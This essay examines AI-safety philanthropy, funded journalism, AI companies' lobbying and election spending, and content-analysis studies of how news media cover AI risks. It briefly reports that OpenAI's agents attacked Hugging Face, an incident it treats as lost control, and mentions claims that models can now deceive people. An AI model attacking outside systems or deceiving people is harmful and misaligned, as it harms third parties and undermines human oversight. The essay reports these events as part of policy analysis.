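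Open Philanthropy first listed its grant for the fellowships at $575,000. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*, a copy of the later record, gives $999,000 for what seems to be the same grant after an increase. Both versions list it under the foundation's work on "growing and empowering the community" of people focused on global catastrophic risks, an odd category for journalism. The donor apparently hoped that fellows would come to share a concern about these risks, or at least take it seriously, while the newsrooms expected reporters.

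In *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its appeal for donations on Manifund, Tarbell argues that newsrooms don't cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists doubt that AI could transform or endanger society within 20 years. Tarbell wants newsrooms to treat the subject at least as urgently as climate change, and hopes to have supported 10,000 "high-quality stories" by 2030.

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Without disputing the story's facts, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell, the program that employed the reporter, was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. It should have included one from the start, because readers had no other way to know about the funding.

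Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" keeps donors from having any say in the fellows' work, and that Tarbell itself never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company confirmed that their own editors are in charge. Crosson found it telling that OpenAI attacked the funding instead of the findings. Tani grants that fellows have produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement within weeks without publishing anything by the fellow.

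A firewall of this kind can stop a donor from changing a story, but Tarbell still chooses the fellows and teaches them which questions matter. These decisions probably affect coverage more than a donor's call to an editor would, and they may also make the journalism better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's reporters had read his papers, asked harder questions than their senior colleagues and made fewer mistakes. He may well be right about their work, but he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation, so someone the fellows write about was helping to pay them.

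Grant records cannot show that money changed the NBC story. OpenAI's conduct was newsworthy, so without the funding another reporter might have found the story, or NBC might have had nobody free to look. To learn more, researchers would have to start from the list of payments and compare what fellows write with what similar reporters write at the same outlets, or what one newsroom published before and after a fellow arrived.

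OpenAI also pays for journalism. In July 2023 it gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and up to $5 million more in credits for its software. The next month it gave New York University's journalism school $395,000 for an ethics program. In 2024 it joined Microsoft in a fund of up to $10 million that helps American newspapers experiment with AI. The $5 million grant for local news was five times what Open Philanthropy had put into the Tarbell fellowships. OpenAI mostly wants newsrooms to use AI, while Tarbell wants them to investigate it, but in both cases news organisations receive money from people they ought to cover.

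Licensing deals are worth much more than either. OpenAI pays publishers to use their articles, and its agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. TIME, The Guardian and The Verge's parent company have all signed such agreements and had Tarbell fellows. TIME has had four, and its former executive editor is now Coefficient's director of communications. A critic who wants to prove that donors bought TIME's coverage of AI therefore has to explain why OpenAI's money did not turn that coverage in OpenAI's favor.

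### Paying for views

Until recently, the donors hardly tried to reach ordinary people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions, and social video is a change of strategy. The experience of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, shows why the change appealed. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another YouTuber to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. "There's this massive awareness gap with the public," said its founder, Andrea Miotti. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have also paid for online video.

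On the other side, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025 and reportedly offered creators $5,000 per video. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's grant for the Tarbell fellowships would pay for about 200 videos. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, told the New York Post that AI "doomerism" would make America fall behind in the race for AI. Creators who warn of losing to China, or of losing control of AI, may have been paid and still believe what they say.

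Disclosure matters more here than in newsrooms, because no editor stands between the sponsor and the audience. American consumer rules require people to disclose when they are paid to promote a product. The rules for political opinions are much looser, and a viewer may be unable to tell whether a young woman talking about AI in her kitchen wrote her own script. SciShow's viewers could at least learn that ControlAI was the sponsor. The "John Doomer" account, which reporters connected to Build American AI, hid its backers and pretended to belong to the other side, which is worse than leaving off a label. Nothing comparable has come out about the safety groups, though they too would be wise to publish what they pay and who approves the scripts.

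The view counts show that money bought exposure, so online video is the best evidence for the donor account of concern among ordinary people. But the counts don't measure whether anyone watched to the end or changed their mind. SciShow already had a large audience that trusted it, and some of its viewers must have been worried about AI before they watched.

### Money from the AI companies' shares

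The next donors are likely to be people who got rich building AI. Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable wealth. Berger said that if the owners gave away a tenth of it each year, their annual giving would be around $40 billion, or "four or five Gates Foundations". Only some of it would go to AI safety, and he admits nobody knows how much. Anthropic's executives like Coefficient, but he insists Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

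Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. If a laboratory like Redwood found something alarming enough to lower Anthropic's share price, that finding would also reduce the fortunes that are supposed to fund future grants. Donors whose wealth depends on the share price therefore have a reason to prefer quiet research to loud warnings, which is the opposite of what Sacks accuses them of. They might also give more after an alarming finding.

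The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the foundation will spend $250 million in 2026 on what it calls AI resilience, after spending nothing on it in 2025. This covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team.

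## What companies' conduct shows about their interest in warnings

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts this with AI executives, who say their own product might wipe out civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down the chance of a catastrophe. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He thinks the AI executives' warnings keep regulators away from harm that people can already document, as the tobacco companies' doubts did.

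### The case against the companies

A warning can also work as an advertisement, because a program that might overpower humanity could presumably do useful work for a business. In July 2026, when it announced a political donation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. That ability is a good reason both to regulate such models and to buy them.

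Warnings can also draw attention away from present-day harms. In early 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were mostly discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September, according to Kayser-Bril, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the sentence about extinction that company heads had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI firms had designed in the United States. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds the executives' warnings of September 2026 suspicious because they came just as Americans of both parties were uniting against data centres. She leaves open whether the executives are sincere, since such talk is "highly convenient" for them either way.

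The last part of the case is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. If legislators come to see AI as something like nuclear technology, they may require licences, audits and tests. Large companies can afford the lawyers this would take, but start-ups can't. Sam Altman of OpenAI did ask a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide body to test the most advanced models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

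Some of Kayser-Bril's history is wrong or incomplete. He writes that American government documents from around 2016 never list societal collapse among AI's risks. But the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2016, described superintelligent machines that might drive humans extinct, and said this concern should have little effect on current policy. He also says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after her speech. Three months after the speech, negotiators agreed on an Act with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission first proposed delaying parts of the law in November 2025. His example of Elon Musk is better supported, since Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered his AI company, xAI.

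### Before there was anything to sell

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, voiced fear of AI before the company had products to sell, which counts against the idea that executives adopted the fear to sell them. In a 2011 interview, he named AI as his number one risk for the century. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* places that interview a year after the company began. Legg told TIME that he used to raise such risks with people to see how they reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

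In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public. In June Altman told a conference audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

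Altman therefore did not invent the fear to sell ChatGPT, which OpenAI released seven years later. He may still have found it useful, since his email went to a billionaire who already shared the fear and soon became one of OpenAI's main backers. Jaan Tallinn, another worried investor, invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. The evidence that companies gained from the fear is strongest for these founding years, when the fear brought them money and staff that an ordinary software firm might not have attracted.

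### What they asked for and what they lobbied for

OpenAI's lobbying was at odds with its public requests for regulation. In September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences, the company sent European officials the *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The paper argued that GPT-3, the company's text generator, was not in itself a high-risk system, and opposed a draft that would have put many such generators in the Act's high-risk category. The final law left that provision out. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

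California's Senate Bill 1047 is a better test of regulatory capture, because large companies should have wanted this kind of law if the theory were right. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also sent letters opposing it. Anthropic asked Wiener for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After he made some of them, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

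Most of the large firms thus fought a law that would have spared their smallest competitors. This could still fit the theory of regulatory capture if the firms want federal rules they can help write, and OpenAI's letter is consistent with that. But this version of the theory is much harder to test, because a company can always say it prefers some other law.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in Illinois (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would exempt the developer of an advanced model from liability if the model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did over $1 billion in property damage. The exemption would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said this approach would reduce serious harm while still letting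 people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, called it "pretty indefensible".

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting catastrophic incidents. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic, the company best known for talking about catastrophe, therefore backed the bill that covered harm to children, while SB 3444, which OpenAI preferred, did not mention it. This doesn't fit the distraction argument, which implies that companies that talk about catastrophe will steer legislators away from present-day harms.

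One episode fits Kayser-Bril's theory better. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Meta refused to sign it. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which deals with catastrophic risks, and complained that other parts of the Act and the code would damage innovation.

### Who plays the danger down

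The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in late 2024 that if talk of extinction served big technology companies, their leaders should be among the people promoting it most. He reviewed their statements and found that Musk was the only current head of such a company to call AI an existential risk outright. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven.

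Lovely also looked at private conduct, since people should speak more frankly in private than when they are selling something. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. An employee of one leading laboratory told Lovely that the founders' worry was usually genuine, citing private conversations with nearly everyone relevant.

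Altman became more optimistic in public as OpenAI grew. In 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and a 2024 essay he wrote on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors and regulators. One of Lovely's readers replied that Altman's record also fits someone who used fear of extinction to get OpenAI started and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, and thought OpenAI had gained more than anyone from hype about the danger. His argument works well against the claim that the whole industry conspired, but much less well against the claim that one company was opportunistic.

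*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a slower pace of AI development. This is the best evidence since Lovely wrote that the leading laboratories share a strategy. If they all slowed together, each could spend less on the race without falling behind. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that competition authorities might not allow it. Google DeepMind's Hassabis agreed only with the direction and said that the details needed work.

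Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who started the exchange, had seen little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023. According to Sharma, Amodei's explanation is that models were then too weak to act on their own or deceive people to any great extent, but no longer are. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was one of the leaders. His change of mind is consistent with both a response to evidence and a wish to protect Anthropic's lead.

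The companies' plans to sell shares aren't clear evidence of their motives either. Amodei published his essay when Anthropic was two months from its stock-market listing, which looks like a good time to advertise, but Lennard, who suspects the executives' motives, concedes that AI stocks fell during that week of warnings. A founder who wanted only a high share price would have had reason to wait until December.

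### Two super PACs

In the 2026 congressional elections, people from rival AI companies paid for opposing campaigns through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future wanted light national rules in place of differing state laws. The Public First network wanted stronger safeguards, and wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed stricter rules.

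The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's fundraising figure comes from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), and Public First's comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
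|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Raised, by its own count | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | Over $80 million by 30 June 2026 |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

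Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs also back likely winners, to reward loyalty and improve their own success rates.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him and a Public First committee spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises a count by the business channel CNBC. Bores lost in June with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at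 $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the total it found they spent on primaries. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but pulled out after many OpenAI employees objected.

It is hard to find one shared strategy in the AI industry. Its leading figures have spent more than $20 million fighting over a single seat, and even within one company, staff have revolted against their president's donations. White, in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, sees a "tug-of-war between competitors" who each want rules that suit them. In this account, the companies act out of self-interest but do not follow a common plan. Both networks do promote AI, though, and neither campaigned for the bans on new data centres that many voters wanted.

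### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun argued that people were using dubious studies to frighten legislators into regulating away open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. White makes the charge from the left, writing that Anthropic's safety efforts often put competitors at a disadvantage and don't protect the public.

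Amodei replied to Sacks that California's SB 53, a transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic (2026) made the same argument when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, in February 2026. It wrote that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models, and that good regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

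This is a good answer on start-ups, but not on larger rivals. A company such as Meta could spend heavily on a model, give it away, and still face every duty in the law. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to America's adversaries, and action against *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. It justifies both on national security grounds, but both would also protect its sales from Chinese companies, so this part of its programme fits the charge best.

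Other demands could seriously hurt Anthropic's business. In July 2026, Anthropic said that governments should be able to fine developers for unsafe practices and to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies such a power could stop. In the same announcement, it brought its gifts to Public First Action to $40 million and said that none of the money may be used to influence an election. That restriction matters less than it appears to, because when Anthropic's money pays for policy advertising, the group can spend more of other donors' money on candidates.

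### Benefit, intent and cause

Critics often treat as one the claims that AI companies benefited from talk of extinction, that they meant to, and that they caused the public's concern. The record supports the first claim for the early years, when the fear helped to raise money. It is less clear that companies still benefited in 2026. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that they had underestimated how much people hated data centres and systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If the warnings were meant to distract voters from data centres, they failed, since 43 cities voted in November to restrict them. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, in his victory speech, attacked technology leaders who build bunkers while warning of extinction.

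There is much less evidence of intent. Historians know what the cigarette companies planned because lawsuits forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. No comparable document shows an AI company deciding to use extinction as a distraction, and the private messages that have come out, such as Altman's email to Musk, show people discussing the danger as if it were real. More lawsuits could change this. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and pushed it, which would be hard to prove from documents even if true.

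The claim that companies started the concern has the least support. Altman was recommending Bostrom's book before OpenAI existed, so the idea reached him from the writers and philosophers who had developed it. Companies did help to spread the concern later, since the 2023 statement on extinction would have got much less attention without the signatures of three chief executives. Their associates' election money probably added little, because most of the advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but not AI.

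The companies also gave people reasons to worry that no company would choose for its marketing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was an example of lost control that campaigners had never been able to offer.

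## What counts of news stories show about coverage

Most people learned about the Hugging Face attack from journalists, whom critics accuse of two faults that seem hard to combine. Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks journalists overemphasize extinction, while Nielsen thinks they mostly repeat what the industry tells them. Both critics can cite real articles, because the press has published so much about AI that there are examples of almost anything. Researchers try to avoid relying on examples by using *content analysis*, in which people or software classify many texts by fixed rules and count the results.

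### How to code a headline

To count news stories, a researcher chooses outlets, a period and search terms, but the search always returns some irrelevant articles. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched twelve English-language news outlets for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles. Some were about Air India, and many mentioned AI only in passing. They used software to select the 8,924 in which AI was a central topic.

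Researchers then write a *codebook*, a list of questions that coders answer about every article, with definitions and examples. For example, a coder might be given the invented headline "Chatbot firm says new model is too dangerous to release". If the questions are about how the story presents AI, the coder will mark a risk, probably misuse, and a negative tone. If they are about what prompted the story and whose view it reports, the coder will mark a product announcement, with a company as the only source. The same headline then counts as evidence of an alarmist press in one study and of a credulous press in another, even though both coders answered correctly.

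Two or more coders then code some of the same articles separately to check whether they apply the rules the same way. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because two people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would still agree half the time. Researchers therefore report how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If chance agreement is 50%, coders who agree on 80% of answers score (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, reached 0.70 on this kind of scale when eleven trained coders sorted what they read into six frames. A high score means that the coders were consistent, but the questions in the codebook may still be the wrong ones.

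The rule for combining coders' answers also affects the counts. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid three online workers to mark each paragraph for particular hopes and fears about AI. They then checked the marks for one fear, military uses, against their own reading. If one worker's mark was enough, the count included every real case that anyone had noticed, but about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were false positives. If two workers had to agree, the count had no false positives but missed 41% of the real cases. They chose to require only one mark, so their figures for particular fears are probably too high.

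Reading 40,000 articles by hand would take too long, so most recent studies use software and check a sample of its work against human coders. Zai and colleagues compared software with human coders on the same newspapers. In stories about progress and about the economy, the human coders found mostly favourable positions on AI, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. An article about an AI that detects tumours contains many negative words, so software that relies on word patterns can easily classify it as bad news. This is a reason for some suspicion about findings on tone that come from software alone.

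### Thirty years of mostly good news

The longest series covers The New York Times from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Coverage fell after 1987, when the AI industry failed to deliver what it had promised, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, but the search found only 231 mentions of that fear in thirty years, even though one worker's judgment was enough to count a mention.

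Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, had himself co-chaired a panel of AI researchers that met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. The newspaper reported the meeting on its front page in 2009. He and Fast mention that this article and technical progress came just before the rise in coverage.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, coded 399 articles from five newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic in 35% of them. Just over half of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and just under half mentioned a risk. Ethics came up in 8% of the articles from 2017 and 27% of those from 2018. The coders also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Articles were specific about misuse, job losses and privacy, but threats to human existence were among the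 vaguest risks, usually with little explanation of how extinction might happen.

*Contending Frames*, a Georgetown University study (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched more than seven million American news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI: as a race between rivals, as killer robots, as the end of work and as a gold rush. Only 2.6% of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of them. The search terms for killer robots included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", but this frame appeared only 480 times. Its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico letter and of heavy campaigning against autonomous weapons, and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four.

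The total is low partly because the method did not count articles that expressed the same fear in other words. The collection also included press releases, so companies wrote a good part of what looks like journalism about an AI race. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 appearances of the race frame.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,098 articles published in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. Software grouped the articles by vocabulary into 14 clusters, such as healthcare, weapons and business, and human coders agreed with 90% of its choices in a test sample. The number of articles peaked in 2018. The tone grew more critical over the decade, and more than half of the articles referred to bias, surveillance, cybercrime or false information. The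 researchers looked for only those four risks, so the study does not measure how often articles mentioned extinction.

Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found a strong increase in coverage, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German research institute CAIS, gives much the same summary, but it relies partly on Fast and Horvitz and on Chuan and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

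The New York Times appears in most of these studies, and its coverage of AI seems to have become less positive before ChatGPT's release. Fast and Horvitz found far more optimism than pessimism up to 2016, but in Nguyen and Hekman's data the newspaper's average tone was slightly negative. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that drawbacks dominated in 43% of the newspaper's AI articles from July 2021 to June 2022, and benefits in 38%. The studies measured tone in different ways, so the size of the change is uncertain.

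The volume of coverage has changed much more than its tone. Vicsek and colleagues also counted AI articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. They found very few before 2016, a peak in 2019, a dip, and then a surge in 2023. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers The Wall Street Journal up to December 2025. The share of the newspaper's articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, or about one in 13.

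Shen wanted to know whether news of AI risks affects share prices, so the search covered many kinds of risk. Shen sorted the articles into 18 recurring themes and matched these to a standard list of seven risk categories. Only four categories had enough material to track: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and economic harm. The category for failures of AI systems, which includes loss of control, did not have enough. But 18 themes is few for ten years of articles, and a smaller subject could easily have been missed.

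### Extinction as a share of AI news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted existential risk separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and obtained the text of 42,853. Of these, 16,312 reported harms or risks. The language model GPT-4o summarised each harm and assigned it to a category. The existential category covers human extinction, loss of control and AI systems that work against human interests.

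An article can fall into more than one category. The middle column gives the researchers' own percentages, and the last column shows the same articles as a share of the whole sample.

| Type of risk | Share of articles that report harms | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
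| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk came up in one article in 14 or one in 36, depending on how one counts. Both figures are rough. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly with each other, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the test summaries into a category that plainly did not fit. The researchers then dropped the categories that GPT-4o handled worst, so the ranking covers only six of the twelve kinds of risk. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from using about three-quarters of the articles they had hoped to include, and newspapers that rely on subscriptions are probably underrepresented.

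Even if the true share were twice as high, fewer than 6% of AI articles would have mentioned existential risk, in a period that included the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the Bletchley summit. If donors who funded journalism hoped to make extinction a dominant topic in the news, they had made little progress by late 2024.

Economic harm was much more prominent, appearing in about a quarter of the articles that reported harms, which fits the everyday account. This prominence may have been fairly new, since Vicsek and colleagues found fear of mass job losses in only five of the 208 articles they studied from the year before ChatGPT.

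Coverage of AI harms differed somewhat with an outlet's politics. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same team, compared American outlets more closely. Those on the right mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36% of their articles on harms, and those on the left in 25%.

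The range of stories counted as discrimination explains this surprising result. Outlets on the right complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match.

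When they covered failures of AI systems, outlets on the left discussed ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while those on the right wrote about machines that might annihilate humankind. The six-country study counted both subjects in one category, so it has no separate figure for extinction. Its right-wing sample was also small, at about 460 articles. Still, the difference fits many left-leaning critics' disbelief at Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026.

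Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined 818 pictures that six print outlets used with articles on AI in 2019 and in 2022–23. The pictures most often showed people, so the red-eyed robots that annoyed the Oxford blogger in 2012 do not seem to have been typical later, at least in Germany.

### Whose voices

Journalists covering AI cite business people more often than any other kind of source. Chuan and colleagues found them in 65% of articles and scientists in 29%. Nielsen found that industry supplied a third of all sources in British coverage in 2018, almost twice as many as universities, and that nearly 60% of articles centred on a company's products, initiatives or announcements.

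Zai and colleagues got lower figures because they used a different unit. They recorded who was speaking each time an article presented AI in a particular light, and they included the journalists themselves. In 1,588 articles from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, published between November 2020 and November 2022, journalists accounted for 63% of these passages, business people for 13%, scientists for 12% and politicians for 3%. Excluding journalists, business people accounted for about 36%.

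The software again produced a different result, with politicians first at 33%. It counted any named person or body that was the subject of a sentence, so a minister who opened a laboratory counted as much as one who gave an opinion about AI.

Vicsek and colleagues found that an article's tone varied with whom it quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such people. This does not prove that the sources set the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch naturally calls the company and a reporter investigating a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. At The New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal.

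Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight stressed downsides. Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32, more than half of which stressed downsides. So journalists were already using people like Coxon as critics four years before he resigned.

A few reporters also choose many of the sources. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 writers in their sample of 3,098 articles, but Cade Metz, who also wrote the book *Genius Makers*, produced close to 200 of the articles, for Wired and The New York Times. The people he chose to interview therefore reached many readers.

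### Alarmist, credulous or both

North American coverage of AI was more negative than coverage in China, India and the Middle East, but less negative than other North American news. Piper and Pearman tested whether American journalists were especially alarmist about AI, using articles from January 2022 to September 2024. They had two language models classify the tone of the AI articles and of 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same search. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the others. In China, India and the Middle East, 13% to 15% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 15% to 25% of the others.

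The researchers also used the language models to identify a moral in each story. Cautionary morals, on matters such as risk and regulation, were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from elsewhere. After the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap fell to 5 points. They conclude that a general habit of negative reporting explains most of the caution. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a cautionary story is negative almost by definition, so adjusting for tone removes part of what they wanted to measure. The simple comparison with other news avoids this problem and is the best evidence against the charge of alarmism.

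The charge that the press was credulous has more support, at least for the years before ChatGPT, when business sources and economic framing were common. But reliance on companies did not always produce hype. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, few articles used grandiose language about AI's promise, more expressed disappointment, and over half mentioned AI's shortcomings. The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of the three newspapers, also ran articles attacking AI hype.

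João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their findings. Journalists at all three newspapers tended to present AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as still open, and they compared it with nuclear weapons and climate change. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part as well as report.

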